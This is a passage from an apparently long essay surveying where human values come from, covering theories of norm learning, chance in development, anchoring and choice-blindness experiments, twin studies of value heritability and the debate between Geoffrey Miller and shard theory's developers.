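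Byrnes replied with a two-step theory. In the first step, anger comes only from ordinary conflicts. If two sisters want different dinners and their parents will buy only one, each sister's pleading makes the other's evening worse, and they get angry with each other. In the second step, everyone notices that people usually get angry at those who do things they dislike, so anger becomes a sign of what someone dislikes. A boy whose hero wears baggy jeans can then show which side he is on by sneering at tight ones, and he enjoys imagining that his hero would approve.

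This seems a reasonable answer to the objection, though Byrnes admits that he has not worked out how a conflict leads the brain to treat a friend as an enemy. The answer also leaves open which norms will emerge. Byrnes accepts this, and expects that people can come to care deeply about almost anything because others do.

### Are abstract values mostly made of language?

*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) gives culture an even larger role. It argues that values like justice and loyalty are mainly concepts that people learn from language, and that innate drives anchor them only loosely. The essay says that much of its account is speculative and that many of the details are probably wrong.

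On this account, a child's brain learns to predict what people will say, much as a language model does. Adults talk constantly about who was brave or selfish, so the child forms clear concepts of bravery and selfishness before she has any strong feelings about them. People use these words alongside others, like "good" and "nasty", that already feel pleasant or unpleasant to her. They also praise her when she is brave. Eventually the concept of bravery itself feels good, and she plans her actions around it.

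Feelings can also spread between concepts that have no logical connection. Suppose a man supports lower taxes, and the people he listens to keep mentioning lower taxes together with stricter prison sentences. His brain comes to associate the two ideas, and he begins to feel warmly about stricter sentences too. The essay uses this to explain why unrelated political opinions go together, and why propaganda can work through repetition alone.

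The essay argues that culture has so much influence because innate drives often don't determine what people do. A starving man doesn't wonder what to do, but someone who is warm and fed gets few strong signals from her body, so she asks what she *should* do, and her culture has taught her what "should" means. This predicts that social roles will be powerful in comfortable times and break down when those roles threaten people's basic needs. It would also explain why people hold contradictory values, fail to live up to them, and sometimes abandon them after reading a book, since nothing in the brain forces these learned concepts to be consistent.

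The argument probably underestimates the body's drives. If Byrnes is right, a well-fed person still gets plenty of reward from being liked, so her drives constrain her more than the essay assumes. Learning a concept is also not enough to make someone value it, since a con man may predict perfectly which actions people will call honest without caring about honesty. Caring may also require an innate concern for what other people feel and think. Language could still determine most of the content of that concern, such as whether people admire a woman for obeying her husband or for leaving him.

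### Are some ages more important than others?

Some kinds of experience seem to have more effect at certain ages, which psychologists call sensitive periods. But human values have nothing as sharply timed as the few hours in which a gosling imprints on its mother.

The best evidence comes from very young children. In the early 2000s, Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah studied 136 children in institutions in Bucharest and randomly assigned half of them to foster care. At three and a half, 49% of the foster group had a secure attachment to their caregiver, compared with 18% of those assigned to stay in institutions. Because the assignment was random, this difference is almost certainly due to foster care. Among children who had never lived in an institution, the figure was 65%. Children who moved to foster care before they were two did better than those who moved later. Attachment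 affects whom a child trusts, and therefore probably whose values she adopts, though it isn't a value itself.

Adolescence may be another such period. Benjamin Cheung, Maciej Chudek and Steven Heine (2011) surveyed people who had moved from Hong Kong to Vancouver. Those who had arrived as children identified more with Canadian culture the longer they had lived in Canada, but those who had arrived as adults did not. However, families choose when to emigrate, and younger arrivals also went to Canadian schools, so age itself may not be the whole explanation.

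Paola Giuliano and Antonio Spilimbergo (2014) used American surveys from 1972 to 2010 to look for lasting effects of recessions in early adulthood. They compared people whose regions had suffered a severe recession when they were between 18 and 25 with people whose regions had not. Those who had been through one were more likely to believe that success depends on luck more than effort, and they supported more help for the poor. The effect lasted for years, and recessions at other ages had less influence. Giuliano and Spilimbergo found a similar pattern in data from 37 countries. The recessions could have changed people's beliefs more than their values, because someone who comes to believe that the poor are unlucky may want to help them without having become more generous.

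Yair Ghitza, Andrew Gelman and Jonathan Auerbach modelled American presidential elections and estimated that political events at age 18 have about three times as much influence on how a person later votes as events at age 40. In Malmendier and Nagel's study of investors, by contrast, recent stock returns had more influence than those from a person's youth. Perhaps people keep updating their opinion of the stock market because new evidence arrives every day, whereas they often choose a political side once and then interpret later events in its favour.

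### Shared ways of learning, different results

In the developmental account, how people acquire values depends closely on human nature, but many of the values themselves depend on it only loosely. Rigoli and Lennon, for instance, assume that innate rewards are the same in all cultures and that cultures differ in what people learn to want. Nearly every child depends on adults, wants approval and imitates people she admires. This could lead her to value obedience in one century and independent thinking in another.

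Researchers disagree about how much of the ability to learn norms is innate. NIMBioS, an American institute for mathematical biology, reported computer simulations in which the ability to internalize norms evolved under a wide range of conditions. The simulations began with groups that already rewarded people for following norms and punished those who broke them, so they support an inherited tendency to adopt norms but do not explain where the first norms came from. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, doubts that people inherit any mechanism specialized for norms. She thinks they inherit general abilities to learn, which many animals share, and that children learn both norms and explicit thinking about right and wrong from the people around them.

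A value is more closely tied to human nature when children everywhere learn the same lesson from experience, for example that hitting makes someone cry. A child in Philadelphia wouldn't learn from any such experience that a widow shouldn't eat fish.

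## How far are human values a matter of chance?

Two sisters can grow up with the same parents and go to the same school, yet one may spend her weekends riding horses and the other repairing clocks. Neither natural selection nor culture obviously explains why it wasn't the other way round. People often call such differences random, meaning that nobody could have predicted them, and the behavioural geneticist Robert Plomin (2024) defines randomness the same way in *Nonshared environment*. A random outcome in this sense still has causes, such as a neuron that happened to grow left instead of right.

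### Four meanings of "random preferences"

Some people who call preferences random mean only that choices are noisy. A woman who slightly prefers coffee may order tea three mornings out of ten, even though her preference never changes. In experiments where people chose between the same two gambles twice, they typically changed their answer about a quarter of the time. This noise makes a value harder to infer from behaviour, but it is unrelated to how the person acquired it.

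Others mean that brains develop differently by accident. One sister might have been born slightly bolder, for no reason anyone could find in her genes or home, and a bold child enjoys horses more.

A different claim is that an arbitrary early choice can produce a lasting taste. A boy takes up the clarinet because the queue for the guitar is too long, and twenty years later he wouldn't want to give it up.

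The broadest claim is that many of our species' values could easily have been different, because natural selection never favoured one answer over another on questions such as whether jazz is better than opera.

All four claims could be true together, but they need different evidence. For instance, an experiment that shows noisy choices does not support the claim that selection left a value open.

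### Identical animals that behave differently

To find out how much accidents of development matter, researchers can raise genetically identical animals in identical surroundings and see whether they still differ. The Amazon molly, a small all-female fish, is well suited to this because its daughters are clones and need no care from their mothers.

Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, raised 94 cloned mollies either alone from birth, with three sisters for the first week, or with three sisters for four weeks. When the fish were seven weeks old, the researchers put each one in an open tank on four occasions and measured how far it swam in five minutes. Lasting differences between individuals made up about 30% of the variation. Fish that had always lived alone differed from each other as much as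 the rest did. In an *Author Correction* (2026), the team reported that they had matched body sizes to the wrong fish. In the corrected data, smaller fish were slightly more active, but the main results stood.

Tiny differences between the tanks could have made the fish behave differently over those seven weeks. Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, therefore looked at the first day of life. They moved 26 clones into separate tanks straight after birth and photographed each one every three seconds, eleven hours a day, for ten weeks. On the first day, consistent differences between fish already accounted for 65% of the variation in hourly swimming speed. These early differences predicted how the fish swam ten weeks later, though the gaps between them had widened by then. Neither a fish's body size nor its mother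 explained the differences.

The cause must therefore have acted mostly before birth, or in the short time before the fish reached their tanks. Plomin thinks it may be noise in the molecular processes that build an animal. He cites experiments in which researchers split mouse embryos to make identical twins, then placed the twins in the same foster mother or in different ones. Twins who shared a womb were no more alike than twins who didn't, so conditions in the womb seem to have had little systematic effect. He suspects similar noise helps make identical human twins differ.

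In a 2020 paper, Gerit Linneweber and colleagues traced a difference in fruit flies' behaviour to a difference in wiring. One group of visual neurons connects less symmetrically in some flies than in others, even when the flies are genetically almost identical. Flies with less symmetrical wiring walked straighter towards an object.

Inbred mice, which are nearly identical genetically, provide an example closer to values than swimming speed or walking straight. According to *Natural variations of adolescent neurogenesis and anxiety predict the hierarchical status of adult inbred mice*, differences in the mice's anxiety and in how many new brain cells they grow in adolescence predict their rank as adults. Accidents of development might work in a similar way in people. A child who is a little more anxious than her sister will find parties less rewarding and books perhaps more so, and by the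 learning rule for reward she will come to value different things. Nobody has followed a human value from such an accident to adulthood, so this remains a reasonable guess.

### Prices based on social security numbers

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) ran the best-known experiments on how arbitrary choices become fixed, reported in *Coherent Arbitrariness*. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote down whether she would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of her social security number. She then wrote down the most she would pay for each, knowing that she might have to buy one of them.

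Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet over 95% of students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball. They seemed to know which was better but to have almost no idea what either was worth. Ariely and colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness, because the first price is arbitrary and later prices are consistent with it.

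Other experiments in the paper used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price. After 132 participants heard the noise, the researchers asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Over nine later rounds, the 10-cent group asked for an average of 40 cents to listen, and the 50-cent group asked for 60. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, and the gap between their prices did not shrink with practice.

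The first number also had more influence than later ones. In an experiment with three different noises, some participants considered 10, 50 and then 90 cents, while others considered the same amounts in reverse. For the last noise, those who had started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents, even though they had just considered 90, while those who had started with 90 asked for 63. In another version, groups of six to eight people bid against each other. Bids within each group converged, but the bids of groups that had started from different numbers stayed far apart. A local custom could form in much the same way.

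In a version with longer noises, participants also ranked the noise against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. Those with high social security numbers had demanded more money to hear the noise, but they ranked it no worse. The number had apparently changed their price without changing how much they disliked the noise, which limits what these results imply about values. Still, *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports three further studies in which some people did not know whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

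### Do the pricing results hold up?

Independent checks matter more than usual here. In 2021 a journal retracted a later paper that Ariely had co-written, on honesty, after other researchers found fabricated data in it. (Ariely denies having fabricated the data.)

The checks have had mixed results. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) repeated the product experiment in a laboratory, with numbers from a computer instead of social security numbers. In the original study, the correlation between students' numbers and their prices had ranged from 0.32 to 0.52 across products. In the repeat, the correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.21 for the 79 students asked for selling prices, and were all close to zero for the 78 asked for buying prices. The numbers also had no effect on prices for lottery tickets.

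Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated an experiment with the unpleasant noise. They found an effect about half the original size, which could have been due to chance, and called this a failure to replicate. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, disagreed because nearly half of the prices in the new experiment were 10 cents or less, so a low starting number could hardly push them down further. The data were also too imprecise to rule out either no effect or an effect larger than the original.

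Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, then tested 392 students, varying whether the numbers came from social security cards or a computer and whether the test took place in a class or a laboratory. They found clear effects, near the middle of the range in earlier studies, but neither variation explained why Fudenberg and colleagues had found so little effect.

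The largest review, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combines 2,601 results on how a starting number influences later judgments of any kind. The average effect is large, even after a correction for unpublished failures. But it is smaller, and sometimes absent, when the number is obviously random or when participants have money at stake, and both were true of the keyboard experiment. So a random number probably does influence what people will pay, though usually by much less than the threefold difference Ariely and colleagues saw. Their experiments with noise lasted about 25 minutes, so they can't show that an arbitrary price turns into a taste that lasts for years.

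### Defending a choice one never made

An arbitrary influence matters more if it carries over into later decisions. *Preference Change Through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) cites coherent arbitrariness as an example. Johansson and Hall have also run experiments on what they call choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for the alternative.

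In the first of these, published in 2005, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women and picked the more attractive face from each pair. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons, but in a few rounds he used a card trick to hand them the other one. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. Many explained why they had picked a face they had actually rejected. One man praised the earrings of the woman in the swapped photograph, although the woman he had chosen wore none.

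The swap can influence what people choose afterwards. In a 2014 experiment, participants who had received the wrong face became more likely to pick that face when they saw the pair again. Swapping also works with opinions. In 2012 Hall and colleagues gave 160 people a questionnaire about moral principles and current moral issues, then secretly reversed two of their answers. About 69% missed at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of what they had just written. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) ran a similar experiment on political opinions and found that people's views were still shifted towards the false answer a week later. The shift was larger among those asked to give reasons.

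This is better evidence than the pricing experiments that an accident can become a preference, because people give reasons for what they believe they chose and then act on those reasons. The effect probably applies mostly to weak preferences. The two faces were often about equally attractive, and few people have a settled view on every moral question in a survey. People would notice at once if the swap involved something they cared about strongly, such as their own child.

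### The same songs in eight worlds

Chance can make whole societies differ only if people copy each other, because accidents that happen to people separately average out. If a million people each tossed a coin to decide whether to love tea or coffee, tea's share would fall between 49.9% and 50.1% about 95% of the time. A second country that did the same would look almost the same as the first.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested how copying affects which songs become popular. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to hear, rate and download. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands, and the researchers treated a song's popularity in this group as a measure of its quality. They randomly assigned everyone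 else to one of eight separate "worlds", where participants could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in each world.

The worlds began alike and had similar participants, so the large differences between their charts had to come from chance and copying. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could finish almost anywhere. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. When the researchers listed songs in order of popularity, which made the download counts harder to ignore, the hits became bigger and less predictable.

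Copying can make a false belief about popularity come true. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, turned the chart upside down so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. Most songs then moved towards their false rank, although the very best eventually recovered. Salganik and Watts (2009) found results similar to those of the original experiment among participants with quite different backgrounds and tastes.

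These experiments measured downloads, and a teenager might download a popular song out of curiosity without liking it more. But download counts also determine which songs people hear, and therefore which ones they can get used to. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger outside the laboratory, where people talk to each other and companies advertise. If so, the music a generation grows up loving could depend heavily on what a few early listeners happened to pick.

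### Manheim's argument: what is left after basic needs

David Manheim, who works on AI safety, has argued that chance is now the main source of many human values. On this view, human values were once fairly simple. People wanted food, sex, victory over their rivals and protection for their families. These goals were hard to achieve, so they took up most of people's effort. Many people today can achieve them easily but keep optimizing among options that all meet the original need, so their choices depend on small differences that never mattered before.

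Suppose a starving man can eat bread, worth 100 units of nourishment to him, or tree bark, worth 5. A quirk of his taste makes bark 3 units more appealing, but he still eats the bread. If he is instead in a supermarket where every loaf is worth 100, a quirk of the same size will determine which one he buys. After years of shopping there, he may develop a strong preference for one kind of bread, such as rye.

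Manheim applies this to moral values too. A general feeling in favour of life once helped people protect their relatives and friends. Now that most of those relatives and friends are safe, people argue about how much the lives of dogs, old people and criminals are worth, and Manheim thinks their answers mostly reflect noise. One reader compared this to a radio receiver that has found its station but keeps adjusting back and forth around it. Manheim worries that the fewer things people need, the more they will find to disagree about.

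Another reader objected that noise isn't needed to explain what people want beyond food and safety, which is mostly status. In this reader's view, the desire for status is as basic and universal as hunger and served the same purpose, because selection favors people who have more descendants than others. The desire stays unsatisfied because not everyone can be above average. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* makes the related point that evolution somehow gave people brains that reliably learn what counts as high status around them.

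Manheim agreed that the desire for status matters even among people who have everything else, but replied that preferences in food and sex don't fit the pattern. Manheim also argued that, apart from wealth and political power, what brings status is largely an accident of history. People can spend a lifetime trying to become the best tennis player, the best player of the video game DOTA or the most cited scientist, but nothing in human nature makes one of these goals rank above another. The reader accepted this, but asked why it should count as complexity in people's values, when they might have one simple value, status, and pursue it wherever they can.

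They then disagreed about whether everyone could win. Manheim suggested that people can find niches where they rank highly, such as left-handed pitching in a minor baseball league, which would leave more room for arbitrary pursuits. The reader replied that a small contest still has losers. People gain overall only if each person cares more about her own niche than the others do.

The reader seems right that the motive is neither random nor new, and Manheim seems right about the form it takes. Manheim's argument is weakest on history. At Sunghir in Russia, about 34,000 years ago, people buried a man and two children with more than 10,000 mammoth ivory beads, which must have taken thousands of hours to carve. These people lived by hunting in an ice age, so elaborate values did not depend on plentiful food. Another reader made a similar point about recent hunter-gatherers, who want happiness,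 meaning and other people's approval much as city-dwellers do.

Calling moral disagreements noise also goes too far without more evidence. Someone who thinks a dog's life matters may have reasons, such as a belief that dogs suffer, and those reasons could be good or bad. Even if her view arose by accident or through evolution, that wouldn't settle whether she is right.

### Which values does chance explain?

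Chance explains a value best when many alternatives would have served a person equally well and nothing pushes her back if she drifts from one to another. This is true, within limits, of tastes in music and food, and also of hobbies and the activities that bring prestige. A chess player could probably have been just as happy with bridge if a friend had taught her that first. As she improves and makes friends at the club, chess becomes more rewarding and she becomes less likely to switch to bridge, so the accident of which game she learned first can have a large effect on her life.

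Chance is a poor explanation for aversion to pain. If accidents of development or early choices determined it, many people would be indifferent to burns, and hardly any are. The few people who can't feel pain usually have a rare genetic mutation. They often injure themselves badly, which shows why natural selection preserved this aversion in everyone else. Care for one's own children is nearly as widespread. Chance may contribute to differences in how patient or affectionate parents are, but it can't explain why almost all of them care about their children.

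Concern for a stranger's child is partly a matter of chance. Few people could watch a toddler walk towards traffic without alarm, and chance does little to explain that. But it might explain why one of those people volunteers on Saturdays at a children's hospital and not at an animal shelter, perhaps because a friend happened to work at the hospital.

This account ties values to human nature more loosely than any other account of where they come from. Biology gives people the capacity to form attachments and limits what they can enjoy, but within those limits, different luck would have given the same person different values. The person might find that unsettling. A student who learns that she offered $56 for a keyboard because of her social security number will probably want to change her offer, since she had no other reason for it.

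People rarely respond that way to other accidents in their lives. A man who met his wife because he missed a train knows he could have married someone else, but he doesn't love her any less for it. By now he loves her for what she is like and for the years they have spent together, not because he missed the train. The clarinettist could say the same about the long queue for the guitar.

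## What do twin studies and cross-cultural surveys show?

If parents instil values in their children, adults who grew up in the same home should have similar values, even if one of them was adopted. If genes matter, identical twins should have more similar values than fraternal twins. Twin studies test both predictions, but they only help explain why people differ, usually within one country. To learn what people everywhere have in common, researchers have to compare societies.

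### How twin studies divide up differences

Identical twins share nearly all their genes. Fraternal twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together in the same home, so if identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins, genes are the likely reason.

Researchers measure the likeness with a correlation. It is 1 if one twin's questionnaire score predicts the other's perfectly, and 0 if twins are no more alike than strangers. In the simplest model, the differences between people have three sources that add up to 1. *A* is the part that goes with genes, *C* is the part due to surroundings that make twins alike, such as their parents' religion, and *E* is everything else. Identical twins share all of *A* and *C*, while fraternal twins share half of *A* and all of *C*:

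identical correlation = *A* + *C*

fraternal correlation = ½*A* + *C*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves ½*A*, which leads to three formulas:

*A* = 2 × (identical − fraternal)

*C* = 2 × fraternal − identical

*E* = 1 − identical

Suppose researchers ask twins how much they value tradition, and the scores correlate at 0.40 for identical twins and 0.20 for fraternal twins. Genes then account for 2 × (0.40 − 0.20), or 40%, of the differences in scores. Shared surroundings account for 2 × 0.20 − 0.40, or 0%, and unshared influences account for the remaining 60%. If the fraternal correlation were 0.30 instead, the split would be 20% genes, 20% shared surroundings and 60% unshared influences.

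Heritability is the share of the differences among the people in a study that comes from genetic differences. A figure of 40% for love of tradition does not mean that 40% of one woman's love of tradition comes from her genes. The figure could also change if the circumstances of the people in the study did. For example, height is probably less heritable where many children go hungry, because differences in diet add to the differences in height.

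The unshared part includes friends and jobs the twins don't share, accidents of brain development, and, as *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* points out, measurement error. Suppose the true correlations for tradition are 0.80 and 0.40, but half the variation in people's scores is random, because some were tired or misread a question. The measured correlations will be 0.40 and 0.20. The formulas will give 40, 0 and 60 as before, although the right answer is 80, 0 and 20.

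Researchers have also found few specific experiences that explain the unshared part. In *Heritability*, Byrnes reports that measurable differences between siblings, such as how their parents, friends and teachers treat them, explain almost none of it. Chance may explain much of it, or the same experience may affect different people differently.

### What could make the estimates wrong?

Critics often object that people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, and that this treatment, rather than genes, could make their values similar. One test looks at twins whose parents are wrong about which kind they are. If treatment were the cause, fraternal twins whose parents think they are identical should be more alike than other fraternal twins. *Heritability* quotes the psychologist Eric Turkheimer as saying that such tests mostly support the twin method, though not well enough to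 take the second decimal place of its estimates seriously.

Similar treatment also does not bias the result if the twins' own genes cause it. Suppose genes make a boy stubborn, his parents respond by being strict, and their strictness makes him dislike authority. The dislike counts as heritable, even though his parents' behaviour was one of its causes.

The formulas also go wrong because people tend to marry those who share their views. This makes fraternal twins genetically more alike than the model assumes, so the formulas underestimate the effect of genes and overestimate that of shared surroundings. When genes work in combination, the formulas err in the other direction. Fraternal twins share half their genes but only about a quarter of combinations of two genes, so they may be much less alike than the model expects. If the correlations were 0.40 for identical twins and 0.10 for fraternal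 twins, the formulas would give 60% for genes and −20% for shared surroundings, and a negative share is impossible.

Studies that add other relatives can correct for some of this, but they need their own assumptions. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* explains that if culture passes from parent to child at the same rate as genes, some models cannot separate their effects without data on adopted children or separated families.

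### How heritable are personal values?

Most twin studies of values use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which defines values as broad goals that guide people's lives. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* calls it the predominant theory in the field. Schwartz lists ten values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (concern for everyone and for nature), benevolence (concern for the people close to one), tradition, conformity and security. They form a circle in which neighbouring values are compatible and opposite values conflict, so someone who cares a lot about stimulation, for instance, tends to care less about security. The ten fall into four groups, with openness to change opposite conservation, and concern for others opposite self-enhancement.

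Twito and Knafo-Noam reviewed every published twin study of values in *Beyond culture and the family* (2020). In most studies, and for most values, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. Statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%. Environmental influences that twins shared generally mattered less, and those they didn't share contributed to every value.

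The estimates vary too widely for any single figure for "the heritability of values" to mean much. Some of the spread comes from small samples and different questionnaires. Schermer and colleagues studied 690 Australian twins in *Phenotypic genetic and environmental properties of the portrait values questionnaire* and found genetic effects of only about 11% to 38% for nine of the ten values, and none for achievement.

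Children show a similar pattern. In *Values in Middle Childhood*, Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam estimated heritabilities of 29% to 47% for three of the four groups of values among seven-year-old twins in Israel, but found none for the fourth, openness to change. In 2016 Christian Kandler and colleagues compared 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11 with their parents. The children resembled their parents mainly because they shared genes, and the largest source of differences among the children was the environment that twins don't share.

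Twin researchers have also looked at beliefs that could influence values, such as whether the world is a safe place. Perizonius, Wesseldijk and colleagues (2025) studied about 9,000 Swedish twins and estimated the heritability of such beliefs at 21% to 49%.

### Moral, political and religious attitudes

Researchers disagree most about morality. In 2016 Kevin Smith and colleagues tested Australian twins on the concerns in moral foundations theory, such as harm, fairness and loyalty, and found that these concerns were neither heritable nor stable over about two years. The Righteous Mind (2016), the website of a book by one of the theory's founders, carried a reply that the first questionnaire was too short and too poor to measure anything. Smith's team then reanalysed the data in ways designed to favour a genetic explanation. Their heritability estimates were still only 12% to 14% from the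 short questionnaire and 23% to 24% from the longer one used later, and models without genetic influence fitted just as well.

Later studies have found more genetic influence. Zakharin and Bates (2022) combined questions into broad moral factors in two studies with 2,020 participants, and found significant heritability. PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* describes a further study by Bates of 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins in Australia. Heritability was 58% for wanting to help everyone impartially and 42% for being willing to harm some people for a greater good. These figures are high for fairly small samples and need to be replicated. But the first suggests that genes contribute to how far people extend concern like the woman's alarm for a toddler she doesn't know.

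There is much more evidence on politics. Peter Hatemi and colleagues combined data on more than 12,000 pairs of twins from nine studies in five democracies. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* (Schwabe, Jonker and van den Berg, 2015) gives the weighted averages as 40% of the variation in political attitudes from genes, 18% from shared environment and 42% from unshared environment.

*Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) is the newest large study. It covers 5,089 people in 1,440 German families, including twins, siblings and parents. Authoritarianism here means wanting obedience and fixed conventions, and social dominance means wanting some groups to rank above others. Genes contributed about equally to both. After correction for measurement error, experiences that family members did not share explained 14%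 of the differences in authoritarianism and 37% in social dominance. About 17% of the differences in authoritarianism cannot be attributed to genes or upbringing alone, because parents passed on both genes for it and a home that encouraged it. The study measured each attitude with just four questions, and people's answers to them were not very consistent.

Rasmussen, Weinschenk and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic and environmental influences on the stability of political attitudes*, followed 2,471 twins for ten years. Both genes and environment helped keep the twins' political views stable, but only environment explained why some of their views changed.

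Religion is the clearest example of how twin-study results depend on what is being measured. Kandler's review of twin and family studies since 1999, reported in India Education Diary's *University of Bremen*, found that genes influence how religious people are, while the environment mainly determines which religion they adopt. Age matters as well. Laura Koenig and colleagues (2005) asked 273 pairs of adult male twins how religious they were now and how religious they had been when growing up. Genes accounted for 12% of the differences in adolescence and 44% in adulthood, while shared surroundings accounted for 56% and 18%. The men were recalling their teenage years, so some may have remembered their families as more alike than they were. *Familial Resemblance in Religiousness in a Secular Society*, based on 2,237 Danish twins, found that shared surroundings had a large influence on answers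 to most of its questions, even among adults.

### Which genes are responsible?

Twin studies do not identify genes. Hatemi and colleagues also searched the genomes of about 11,000 people and found no variant with a reliable link to political ideology. They attribute this to thousands of variants each having a tiny effect. Studies with enough people can detect such variants. *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates from a large-scale genetic association study* (2025) combined data on 611,000 to 1.14 million people and found 1,257 variants associated with personality.

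Added together, though, known variants usually explain much less than one would expect from twin studies. Live Science's *1 million people's genes reveal the heritability of the Big Five* puts the twin estimate for personality at roughly 50%. Methods based on measured genes can give 5% or less for some traits, according to *Heritability*. Byrnes thinks that for personality the gap comes mostly from combinations of genes, which these methods miss. Others suspect that the twin estimates are too high. Either way, it would be unwise to treat 40% as a measurement of genetic influence on values, though it is much better established that genes have some influence.

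### Miller's case against shard theory

In 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used this research to criticize shard theory. He called it a "relatively Blank Slate" theory because it starts with a few crude innate rewards that everyone shares and leaves the rest to learning. Miller argued that if such a theory were right, people's values would differ mainly because their families and cultures differ. Twin studies point instead to genes and show little lasting effect from the family.

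Miller also thought shard theory implied that genes act before birth, so their influence should fade as experience accumulates. But genetic influence on many traits grows with age. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, and one study found that the heritability of helpful behaviour increased between the ages of two and seven. Finally, shard theory assumes that the fine wiring of the cortex begins mostly at random, whereas brain scans of twins show genetic influence throughout the cortex.

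Shard theory's developers replied that their theory doesn't predict any particular heritability. They guessed that genes explain roughly half of the differences in a typical trait, including values. The theory is about how genes influence such traits, given that genes probably cannot locate a learned concept in the brain. Turner gave the example of mathematical skill, which seems to be heritable. Natural selection can hardly have encoded algebra, because ancestral humans had no use for it. Genes might instead affect how quickly certain brain regions learn or how their neurons first connect.

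Byrnes saw no conflict either, since genes lay out the brain's large-scale wiring in his account too. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he argues that learning from reward predicts heritable values. People inherit somewhat different reward functions, and over the years each person finds the ways of living that suit their own. If a girl's innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing but nobody she knows expresses them, she cannot adopt them until she grows up and hears them, so her genes will influence her values more as she ages.

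Byrnes also explains why parents might have so little lasting effect. A parent may praise a child a few times a day, often for the wrong thing, and the child may not enjoy the praise. But a child who enjoys defiant thoughts can be rewarded by them 3,000 times a day, always at the right moment. He will learn how to behave around his parents, but later he will learn how to behave elsewhere. This explanation requires that adults keep learning, and some values do shift quickly in adulthood. Gallup found that 27% of Americans supported legal same-sex marriage in 1996 and 71% in 2023, too large a change to be due only to younger people replacing older ones.

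Some direct evidence indicates that genes can influence values through temperament. Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016), in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, calculated a score from many genetic variants associated with neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distress. The score's relationship with values rose and fell smoothly around Schwartz's circle. If genes that make people anxious also make security attractive, then genes can influence how much people value security without there being a gene specifically for that value.

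Miller was not fully persuaded, pointing out that nobody can explain in detail how genes build a hand, so our failure to imagine how they could encode a fear of death proves little. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks genes could not encode such a fear. But twin studies cannot show that Miller is right about how genes influence values, because heritability would look the same whether genes encoded a value or made people more anxious. Twin studies do rule out the idea that families create most of the lasting differences in values, a view Pope and Turner do not hold. Pope and Turner had said very little about innate differences between people, and accepted that they should have been clearer.

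### What heritability leaves out

Genes give people two arms, but the number of arms has low heritability because differences in it come mostly from accidents. *Heritability* uses this example to distinguish the causes of a trait from the causes of differences in it. Aversion to pain or love for one's own children could be almost entirely genetic and still have low heritability if nearly everyone has it to a similar degree. Conversely, divorce is heritable even though genes don't encode the idea of marriage.

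Heritability can also reflect social causes. Turkheimer repeats an example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks, in which a society despises and neglects red-haired children, who do badly on intelligence tests as a result. Genes for red hair would then look like genes for low intelligence. Moore and Shenk (2016), in *The heritability fallacy*, conclude that heritability is almost useless for understanding what causes a trait. They are right that heritability alone cannot explain where a value comes from, but "almost useless" goes too far, because we can learn something about parenting from a low figure for shared surroundings.

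Culture can have a large effect on values even if the shared home has a small one. Twins in a German study all grew up with German schools, laws and television. Any effect these had on everyone would not appear as a difference between German families, just as a study of only Germans would reveal little about why they speak German.

### Do people everywhere have the same values?

*Values, motivation, and physical activity among Chinese sport sciences students* reports that Schwartz's circle has held up in more than 100 countries. In 2001 Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared how nations rank the ten values, using samples of teachers from 56 nations, students from 54 and broader groups from 13. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism usually ranked highest, and power, tradition and stimulation lowest. In 83% of the samples, the ranking correlated at 0.80 or more with the average ranking.

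Teachers and students may be more alike across countries than farmers or soldiers are, so these samples probably overstate the agreement. People may also rate benevolence highly because it sounds good. The questionnaires work better in some places than others, although *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* found moderate to high consistency in many of the samples it reviewed. Schwartz and Bardi explain the shared ranking largely by what any society needs to function. If so, people could have arrived at the ranking through culture, without inheriting it genetically.

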